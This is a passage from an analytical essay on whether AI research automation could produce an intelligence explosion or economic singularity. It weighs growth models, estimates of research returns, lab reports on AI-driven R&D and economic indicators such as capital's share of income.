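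Machines passed the human total in arithmetic around the 1960s. If everybody alive in 1960 could do one simple sum a second, which is a generous estimate, the human total was 3 billion a second. Extrapolating back from Hilbert and López's figure of 6.4 × 10^18 computer instructions a second in 2007, at their growth rate of 58 per cent a year, gives 3 billion in about 1960. The date could easily be several years out, because the early machines may not have followed that trend exactly and an instruction isn't quite a sum.

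By 2007, when the world had 6.6 billion people, computers could do about a billion times as much arithmetic as all of them combined. Kurzweil had chosen the same margin for his singularity in a book published two years earlier. Machine arithmetic changed science, banking and much else, and it ended the job of the human "computer", who did calculations for a living. But it did not set off runaway progress. American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, soon after machines passed the human total in arithmetic. People still had to decide which calculations were worth doing and what the answers meant.

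The fact that machines passed the human total in muscle power and arithmetic uneventfully does not show that passing it in research labour would be equally uneventful, because those are narrow inputs and research labour is general. An engine cannot invent a better engine, and a calculator cannot choose its next problem. A machine that could do all of a researcher's work would not be limited by tasks left to humans, and it could also work on improving itself.

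Still, the difference is smaller than it first appears. Early steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Both technologies helped improve themselves for a long time without runaway growth, because people, materials and money still limited each round of improvement.

More importantly, the reply depends on the assumption that machine labour is general. Comparing totals can't support that assumption, because a million copies of a narrow system are still narrow. The evidence on generality is mixed so far. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If AI becomes general enough to do every part of research, progress could accelerate sharply whether its total is then half the human total or fifty times as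 large.

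## Measuring whether AI progress speeds itself up

The return on research is how much a technology improves when more research goes into it. If AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress will accelerate or slow down depending on whether this return is above or below a threshold. Total human cognitive output need not be a threshold of this kind, since machines could pass it without any change in how progress behaves.

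### Where the threshold lies

Call the level of a technology A and the research effort that goes into it L. A could be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Leaving out a constant, the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use has the form

growth rate of A = L^a × A^(−b).

As before, a reflects how much extra effort speeds things up, and b reflects how much harder improvements get. If people do the research and their effort, L, grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at a/b times that of L. The ratio a/b is the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times A doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once.

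Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(a − b).

If r is above 1, a is larger than b and every improvement raises the growth rate, which gives a hyperbolic curve with a pole. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, a case Good overlooked, AI can go on improving itself forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

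The table sets b to 1, so that r equals a, and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling takes | Time until A has grown 1,024-fold | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 years | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 years | 13.9 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 20.2 years | never |

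So r = 1 is a real threshold, but knowing this doesn't give us a date. Lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 almost doubles the wait for the pole, and lowering it to 1 removes the pole. It is also hard to tell early on whether r is above or below 1. The second doubling takes about eleven months if r is 1.1 and thirteen if r is 0.9, so an observer would have to time each doubling to within a few weeks.

The equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next, but real AI improves in generations, with people and machines building a model that then helps to build its successor. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can become infinite only if the time each generation takes also rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation is 10 per cent better than the last and the first takes a year. If better AI shortens each generation in proportion, infinitely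 many generations fit into eleven years. But if training and testing a model always takes at least three months, progress settles into exponential growth of 46 per cent a year, from four generations a year.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers argued about the same condition before anyone had much data. In the best-known version, a 2010 paper called *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, David Chalmers argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that somebody will then extend the same methods to build AI more intelligent than any person, and that this AI will lead to one as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each AI can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains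 multiply without limit.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers pointed out that small differences between people seem to matter a great deal, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would not have. This shows that returns to intelligence can be high at one point on the scale, but the thesis holds only if they stay high all the way up. Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the things that could make the thesis false.

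Seemingly small changes to the thesis make a big difference to the outcome. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum post, calls the thesis the straight exponential model and compares it with one in which cognitive ability and "metaknowledge" each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. The post's simulations of this second model, with a range of values, produced a very sharp takeoff. The takeoff is sharp because, if the two quantities start equal and share the same constant, each grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is von Foerster's doomsday equation.

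David Thorstad replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such a surprising claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers had not provided it. His main objections were:

- Good ideas get harder to find.
- Progress depends on many inputs, and the slowest of them can hold back the rest.
- Hardware will run into physical and economic limits.
- Exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

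The first objection is true of almost every field, but it shows only that b is above zero. An explosion is still possible if a is larger than b. The last objection depends on how much each rating point improves an AI's research ability. If each point makes an AI 15 per cent better at research, a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in research ability. Thorstad is right that Chalmers assumed what he needed, but the general observation that returns diminish doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky had already identified the missing quantity in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and finding out whether they are high enough requires measuring them.

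### Estimates of r

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb provided the standard data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the number of researchers in a field with how fast the field progressed. To keep chip density doubling every two years, the industry needed 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

That figure implies quite a high r, although people often cite it as evidence against an explosion. An 18-fold rise in effort is just over four doublings, and density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r was around 5. Density didn't grow explosively because chips weren't doing the research. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found much worse returns, equivalent to an r of about a third. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents give almost the same number (0.75/2.4 = 0.31).

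Software matters most here, because developers can copy an improvement immediately, without building a factory. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating r. They put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, one of their best-documented cases. Their estimates for other kinds of software fell on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

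In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought modelled a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58 per cent. If b is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, an r of 3.6 gives a pole after fourteen months, while an r of 0.4 gives none.

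*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, estimates r for AI itself. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper uses one estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Staff at leading companies and the supply of chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the estimate of r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the threshold.

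Researchers disagree about how fast the algorithms improve, so that result is less informative than it sounds. The next table shows the same division for every estimate Cunningham's team lists, assuming in each case that research effort tripled.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | initial training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | initial training, largest models | 0.83 |
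| 3-fold | initial training | 1 |
| 3.5-fold | the whole process of making a model | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | the whole process, 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

The first two rows also show that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale. Some of the gains may therefore depend on increasing computing power, which would make the true r of software alone lower than the values in the table.

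AI can speed up its own progress through the economy as well as through software research. Better AI earns money, which buys chips, which are used to make better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Ord thinks models of this kind make a pole (infinite growth in finite time) look easier to reach than it is.

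### What the laboratories report

The equation assumes that AI does all the research, so it matters how much of it AI does now. The most detailed answer is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype published on 17 September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company listed about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result.

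The ratings use a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI collaborates, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

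A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss, even though Claude assessed its own work and outsiders cannot check the records. But the share of tasks Claude does is not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If all tasks took equally long and were done one after another, and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If people spent as long supervising Claude as they used to spend on those tasks, the work would go no faster.

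Anthropic also tests more directly whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. In September it judged that this had not happened. Outsiders have had reason to be wary of such judgements, because METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate greatly well before full automation.

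In its November report, the newest evidence, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and as guessing that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, these figures imply that AI alone would make progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast. METR used private data and Anthropic's internal capability index, so outsiders cannot replicate the estimate.

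OpenAI's figures look much less impressive. The company recorded how often its models finished real research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* reports that even on tasks of less than fifteen minutes, the models succeeded unaided only 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about fifteen minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's software tests, the comparable task length for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was three hours.

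Ramez Naam, a technology writer, concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. That seems right about the level, but the flat trend in the success rate is harder to interpret. Researchers choose which tasks to give the models, and they probably choose harder ones when the models improve. The success rate could then stay the same while the models did far more. Spending also rose sharply just as Naam's figures end. Willison (2026) describes a chart showing that OpenAI's median researcher used about $150 of coding agents a day in early July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

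Output per engineer has risen as well. Anthropic says that its contributors merge about eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a note listed by METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity for ordinary software suggests a gain of at most 26 per cent in the equal-weight formula used earlier. Kwa's figure requires research code to be considerably more useful than ordinary software.

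### Low-hanging fruit

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem of self-reporting. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR estimated the human effort involved by interviewing two leading contributors and by having an AI model assess each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain. At that rate, the full 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, nearly three years of one person's work, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed.

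METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program of March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. Their contributions were small. This is a hard test, because people had already found the easy improvements.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models that observation by comparing an agent working on an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks all the apples within its reach, and running it longer yields no more. A new AI model has a longer reach, so it brings another round of improvements. An explosion depends on whether each round is enough to produce a model with an even longer reach. A burst of improvements after a new model arrives would occur in either case, so it doesn't show whether an explosion is under way.

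Agents may be getting better at deciding what to do next in a research project. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on these decisions. According to Cunningham's team, Anthropic's 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Poor choices of this kind led the NeurIPS authors to reject two agent-written papers.

### Have the capability curves bent?

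If AI were already speeding up AI progress a great deal, measures of AI ability should show it. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI's September 2026 figures show the best score rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and about 16 points a year over roughly the last year, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

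The index did speed up once, in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. This is a much better test than Pedersen's because it can reject a curve that has the right general shape but predicts poorly. Three of the four measures had accelerated because of reasoning models. This looks like the effect of one important invention rather than of AI speeding up its own progress, since AI could do little research at the time. The index has climbed at a nearly steady rate since then.

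The index rises by about 4.5 points each time the effective computing behind a model doubles, through more chips or better algorithms. A steady rise of 14 to 16 points a year therefore means that effective computing is growing 9- to 12-fold a year. This growth is exponential, with no sign that the doubling time is shrinking.

But a change would show up slowly in the index. If algorithms get three times as efficient each year, they contribute about 7 points of the yearly rise. If AI doubled the pace of that work, the index would gain an extra 7 points a year, or fewer than 2 in the first three months. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so a 2-point gain could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good release. The steady trend is therefore good evidence against a runaway loop up to the summer of 2026, but weak evidence about the autumn. It also fits poorly with METR's November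 estimate. If the whole field had sped up as much as Anthropic since late 2025, the public index should have shown more than a move from 14 to 16 by September. Perhaps Anthropic was catching up, or its internal index gives more weight to the skills it works on most.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, also sped up in early 2024, to a doubling about every three and a half months. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At 15 points a year, this gives a doubling every four months, so the two measures agree fairly well. Forecasters would most like to know whether the doubling time has started to shrink, but METR can't currently measure this because its tasks are too short for the best models.

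### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham's team combined the pieces into one condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without faster growth in people or chips, if

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires effort to grow by about 15 per cent per point, continuously compounded.

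To see how far off that is, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier tools had found no clear benefit to engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold benefit from Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, though they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The table shows how the strength of the loop depends on the fourfold figure, with r kept at 1.

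| Productivity gain over 16 index points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (needs 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 0.11 |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. Naam says it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His range corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold gain in this table, while surveys of technical workers outside Anthropic put the gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. The two views therefore differ largely over how much AI helps researchers today.

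Both conclusions depend on r. If the 10-fold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress is right and research effort only tripled, r is 2.1 and a fourfold gain gives a strength of 1.2, which would mean the loop is already self-sustaining. Neither assumption is very safe, since research effort has probably also grown faster lately. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Even so, a reasonable change to one input is enough to reverse the answer. In METR's note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

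The average can also mislead. Suppose researchers became twice as productive over the first 12 of those 16 points and twice as productive again over the last 4. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last 4 would be 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

Amodei wrote in September that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for regulation and a broader slowdown, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The same month, 22 researchers tentatively extrapolated in a paper that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Noahpinion reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI quickly went from useless to brilliant by applying huge persistence to easy problems. The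 analogy is weakest for ideas that can be tested only by training a large model.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a view closer to Naam's. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, r could still be above 1.

Part of the disagreement is over the term "recursive self-improvement", which, as METR notes, some people use for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Amodei's sentence is true in the first sense even if the loop has a strength of 0.2, and Naam denies only the second. The forecast for 2028 is also about how much of the work AI will do, and AI could do all of it with r at 0.8.

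### An observation that would separate them

The views predict different increases in how much research a team gets done, with the same computing, when it moves to a better model. Suppose the two models are 8 points apart on Epoch's index, which is about half a year's progress. If Naam is right, the better model should raise output by 13 to 28 per cent. At the 9 per cent per point that Cunningham's team inferred, output should double. If the loop has reached the threshold, output should rise about 3.4-fold.

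Those predictions differ enough for a fairly small trial to distinguish them. A company could randomly assign research teams the older or newer model and compare how much the two groups improved training efficiency. It would have to measure efficiency directly, because tasks completed, code merged and staff's perceived productivity can all rise without it. The trial would also have to count failed experiments and cover work that takes weeks, or it would mostly measure quick, easy successes. A second trial that varied the number of researchers and the amount of computing would help to estimate r. No company has published either kind of trial.

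Without trials, outsiders can watch how progress responds to its inputs. Computing, staff and spending are all growing quickly now, so one would expect ability to rise steadily with or without a strong feedback loop. If the growth of computing slowed, ability rising as fast as before would favour Amodei's view, while a matching slowdown in ability would favour Naam's. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to salaries. That share should rise as machines replace researchers. Todd watches the price of computing, because rapidly improving algorithms would make each chip more valuable.

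Most of this information is private. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

Crossing the threshold might also have a limited effect. Cunningham and colleagues show how a loop can run above 1 for a while and then fall back once AI has used up the improvements it is good at. A program that already runs at half the speed a chip allows, for example, can at most double its speed. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities, such as writing code and optimising algorithms, which AI can practise and check by itself. AI might then get better at building AI faster and faster, while its usefulness in hospitals, factories and offices improved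 no faster than before.

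## Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

If AI starts improving hospitals, factories and offices faster and faster, the change should eventually show up in output, wages and profits. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; journal version 2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what a singularity would look like in economic data. He defined it as a sharp acceleration of economic growth driven by computing and AI, and took growth of 20 per cent a year as the mark of its arrival.

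Roodman fitted a curve to past output and read off a date. Nordhaus instead asked which way several economic series should move if computing were about to speed up the economy. A pattern across many series is harder to match by accident than one rising curve, and anyone can check it again each year. Nordhaus hoped this approach would let economists "keep a running scoreboard".

### Two routes to faster growth

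Nordhaus pointed out that better computers don't necessarily speed up economic growth. People can't eat electronic output, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here means how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

The demand-side route depends on what people buy. Suppose the economy produces only information and handicrafts, and productivity rises by 10 per cent a year in information but not at all in handicrafts. Consumption then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. If the elasticity is above 1, people buy so much more information as it gets cheaper that its share of spending rises, which raises average growth. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks and growth drifts towards the handicraft rate of zero. The economist William Baumol had called the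 second case a cost disease, so Nordhaus called the first "cost euphoria".

This route has a ceiling, because the average can never exceed the faster of the two rates. In the example, growth stops at 10 per cent, half of Nordhaus's threshold. It is also slow. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at

(elasticity − 1) × (difference in productivity growth),

which is 2.5 per cent a year if the elasticity is 1.25. Nordhaus noted that this would raise computers from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent of spending in a decade, almost exactly what happened after 2000. At the same pace, they would take about 156 years to reach half.

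Growth has no ceiling on the supply-side route, in which capital replaces labour. Suppose computers and software get 10 per cent better each year and earn a share *a* of all income. This raises output by *a* × 10 per cent. People save part of the extra output and buy more computers, which adds another *a*² × 10 per cent, then *a*³ × 10 per cent, and so on. The total increase is *a*/(1 − *a*) × 10 per cent.

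Growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year if capital's share of income is 20 per cent, at 10 per cent if the share is 50 per cent, and at 40 per cent if it is 80 per cent. When the elasticity is above 1, capital's share keeps rising as capital improves, and the growth rate rises without limit as the share approaches 100 per cent.

Capital takes time to build up, so growth lags behind these figures. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a fixed number of workers, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share is about 80 per cent, and exceeds the plotted range after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

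Growth keeps rising in the simulation, but output is finite on every date, so there is no pole. There is also no intelligence explosion, because the rate of innovation never changes, as *Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Robin Hanson, pointed out. Nordhaus's singularity could therefore happen even if AI never speeds up AI research.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus tested the demand-side route once and the supply-side route six times, using American data up to about 2013.

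| Series | What it should do | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods with fast-falling prices | Take a growing share | Share fell slightly | Negative |
| 1. Productivity growth | Speed up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, slightly less after 1990 | Negative |
| 2. Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Rose nearly half a point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| 3. Capital prices relative to wages | Fall ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
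| 4. Capital relative to output | Rise very fast | Fell slowly | Negative |
| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rose from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Positive |
| 6. Wage growth | Speed up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative, but that count overstates the evidence against a singularity. Tests 3 and 4 are not independent, because they use much of the same information. The two positive tests, 2 and 5, are also the ones Nordhaus thought perhaps the most useful, because they don't rely on price indexes that may miss improvements in quality.

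Both positive tests suggest that the singularity is far away. Capital's share, rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take twenty years. The summary table in the working paper gives 100 years, which would be about 2115. For information capital, Nordhaus says the singularity is more than a century away. Extending his figures at their average percentage growth since 1960 gives a date in the 2140s.

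These dates are very rough. The 80 per cent threshold comes from a simulation in which only information technology counts as capital, but the income data also include rents, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. Test 5 has a similar problem, because nearly all the rise after 1990 came from counting research and development as information capital. Information-processing equipment and software made up 5.2 per cent of private capital in 1990 and 5.3 per cent in 2012.

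The demand-side result is also less clear for recent years. Over the whole period from 1929, people tended to spend less on goods that got relatively cheaper. From 1990 to 2013 they tended to spend slightly more on them, though that could be due to chance. Prices fell in all six information sectors that Nordhaus examined, but only three gained a larger share of spending.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied with two calculations in the working paper, but made arithmetic errors in both. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP, so understating productivity growth in those products by 10 per cent a year would understate overall growth by 0.25 points a year, not the 0.025 he wrote. His assumptions about free internet use give a value of about $400 billion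 a year, three times the figure he printed, and would add roughly another 0.1 points.

With these corrections, unmeasured gains could turn the flat productivity record into a modest rise, but one far short of a singularity. Apart from the arithmetic, Nordhaus pointed out that earlier statistics missed most of the value of indoor plumbing, anaesthetics and antibiotics, so adding the missing value to every period might make recent growth look worse by comparison.

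### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth still shows no clear break. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported that American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but output per hour was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found that between 2002 and 2024 real GDP growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

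Capital's share has continued to rise. In the same statistical release, labour's share of income in American nonfarm business was 53.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 46.2 per cent for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, that remainder would reach 80 per cent in about 72 years, so his date of 2100 has hardly changed. Language models can't explain most of this rise, because it began around 2000.

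How fast computing prices fall depends on what is being priced. Nordhaus wrote that the cost of a computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. This looks too high, since his chart covers only sixteen powers of ten, which implies a fall of at most 40 per cent a year. The sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book also implies about 40 per cent, so the fall in hardware prices shows no acceleration. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen much faster, by 92 per cent a year on Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall. But in China the average price customers paid for model services nearly doubled into 2026. Test 3 in any case covers all capital, including buildings, and computers were only 0.5 per cent of the total in 2012.

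Investment has changed the most. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth. The net effect was smaller, because companies imported much of the equipment, and imports don't count towards GDP.

An investment boom is easy to mistake for a rise in productivity. When a company builds a data centre for $1 billion, the building work and any equipment made in the country count towards GDP that year, even if the data centre then stands idle. Productivity rises only later, if the data centre helps people produce more than they otherwise would. Investment also adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing, so if companies spend the same sum two years running, the second year's spending adds nothing to growth.

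The boom should make test 5 more positive, since it adds computers to the capital stock. But a railway mania would have added railways to the capital stock in the same way. To tell whether the spending supports an acceleration, we need to know whether customers will pay enough for what the data centres produce.

### When a good gets cheap

The economist John Quiggin has asked that question since he reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), published on 19 October, reprints the review because he thought it already contained the analysis needed in a new debate about AI and growth.

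He argues, first in *The singularity and the knife-edge* and again in the *Singularity draft review*, that cheaper computing could have one of two effects. Computers might go on doing much the same things at almost no cost, in which case computing would become a tiny part of the economy and its contribution to growth would fade to zero. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, each of which would then improve at the pace of computing.

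Quiggin's example of the second effect was communications, where he said the annual rate of progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 per cent to 70 per cent. He cited the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in fifteen years, which implies about 50 per cent a year, still far above the earlier rate.

Whether total spending on computing rises or falls as its price drops depends on the elasticity of demand. Spending rises if a 1 per cent fall in price increases use by more than 1 per cent, and falls if use increases by less. The table shows what happens in a year when the price of AI falls 13-fold.

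| Elasticity of demand | Use of AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Rises 8-fold | Falls by 40% |
| 1 | Rises 13-fold | Unchanged |
| 1.25 | Rises 25-fold | Rises by 90% |

In all three cases, a chart of token use would look like an explosion, but only spending shows whether AI is becoming a larger part of the economy.

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1. He overstated the danger for ordinary computing. With an elasticity of 1.25 and prices falling by 10 per cent a year, the shift in spending takes more than a century, as the demand-side example showed, so the economy could look steady for a long time even if the elasticity is not very close to 1. AI prices are falling fast enough to make growth much more sensitive to the elasticity. At the same elasticity, with prices falling 13-fold a year, AI could go from 1 per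 cent of spending to half in about seven years.

In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above 1. On 29 November 2026, in a repost with a new introduction, he wrote that for decades it had been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy stayed broadly constant. He now finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others largely unchanged. In that case, he expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He cited a chart suggesting that spending on tokens had flattened, but admitted that nobody can tell for sure. A few months of spending data can't settle the question, because models improve while their prices change, and better models attract more customers at any given price.

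### Could growth reach double digits?

Quiggin was responding to a debate about *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they think economic growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. Imas is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to Patel.

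They suggest thinking about how rich we will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. At 16.6 per cent a year, it would be ten times as large after fifteen years and a hundred times as large after thirty. Someone who finds a hundredfold increase in thirty years implausible should also doubt a growth rate of 16.6 per cent.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour. They argue that such a forecast needs five assumptions to hold together:

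- AI takes over work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Somebody can afford the output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI takes over research, so technology itself improves explosively.

The second assumption is Quiggin's point in another form. If people spend their savings from cheap software on childcare, live music and land, those slower sectors will determine how fast the economy grows. The fifth assumption seems less necessary than they suggest, because growth in Nordhaus's simulation passes 20 per cent without it.

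Moll and Imas have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. This is safer than their 10 per cent claim, because they would still win if growth reached 14 per cent.

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives a similar reason for delay. In his model, the whole economy has weak links like those that Demirer and colleagues described in software. American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually takes over almost every weak link, but he thinks this may take decades. He finished the paper before he went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

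### How fast is explosive?

Economists who model explosive growth often use 30 per cent a year as the benchmark, about ten times the recent growth rate of the world economy. *On Not Feeling the AGI* notes that GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, can produce growth that fast. In GATE, companies invest in computing, more computing lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. The early signs are therefore rising investment and a rising share of tasks that AI can do, which lead to faster growth.

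The benchmarks in this debate differ enormously:

| Growth a year | Economy doubles in | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | American output per person over 150 years |
| 5% | 14 years | Jones's acceleration |
| 10% | 7.3 years | The level Moll and Imas think extremely unlikely |
| 15% | 5.0 years | Moll and Imas's bet |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's singularity |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Explosive growth |
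| 100% | 1 year | Yearly doublings in the 2030s, which an Anthropic researcher advises people to plan for |

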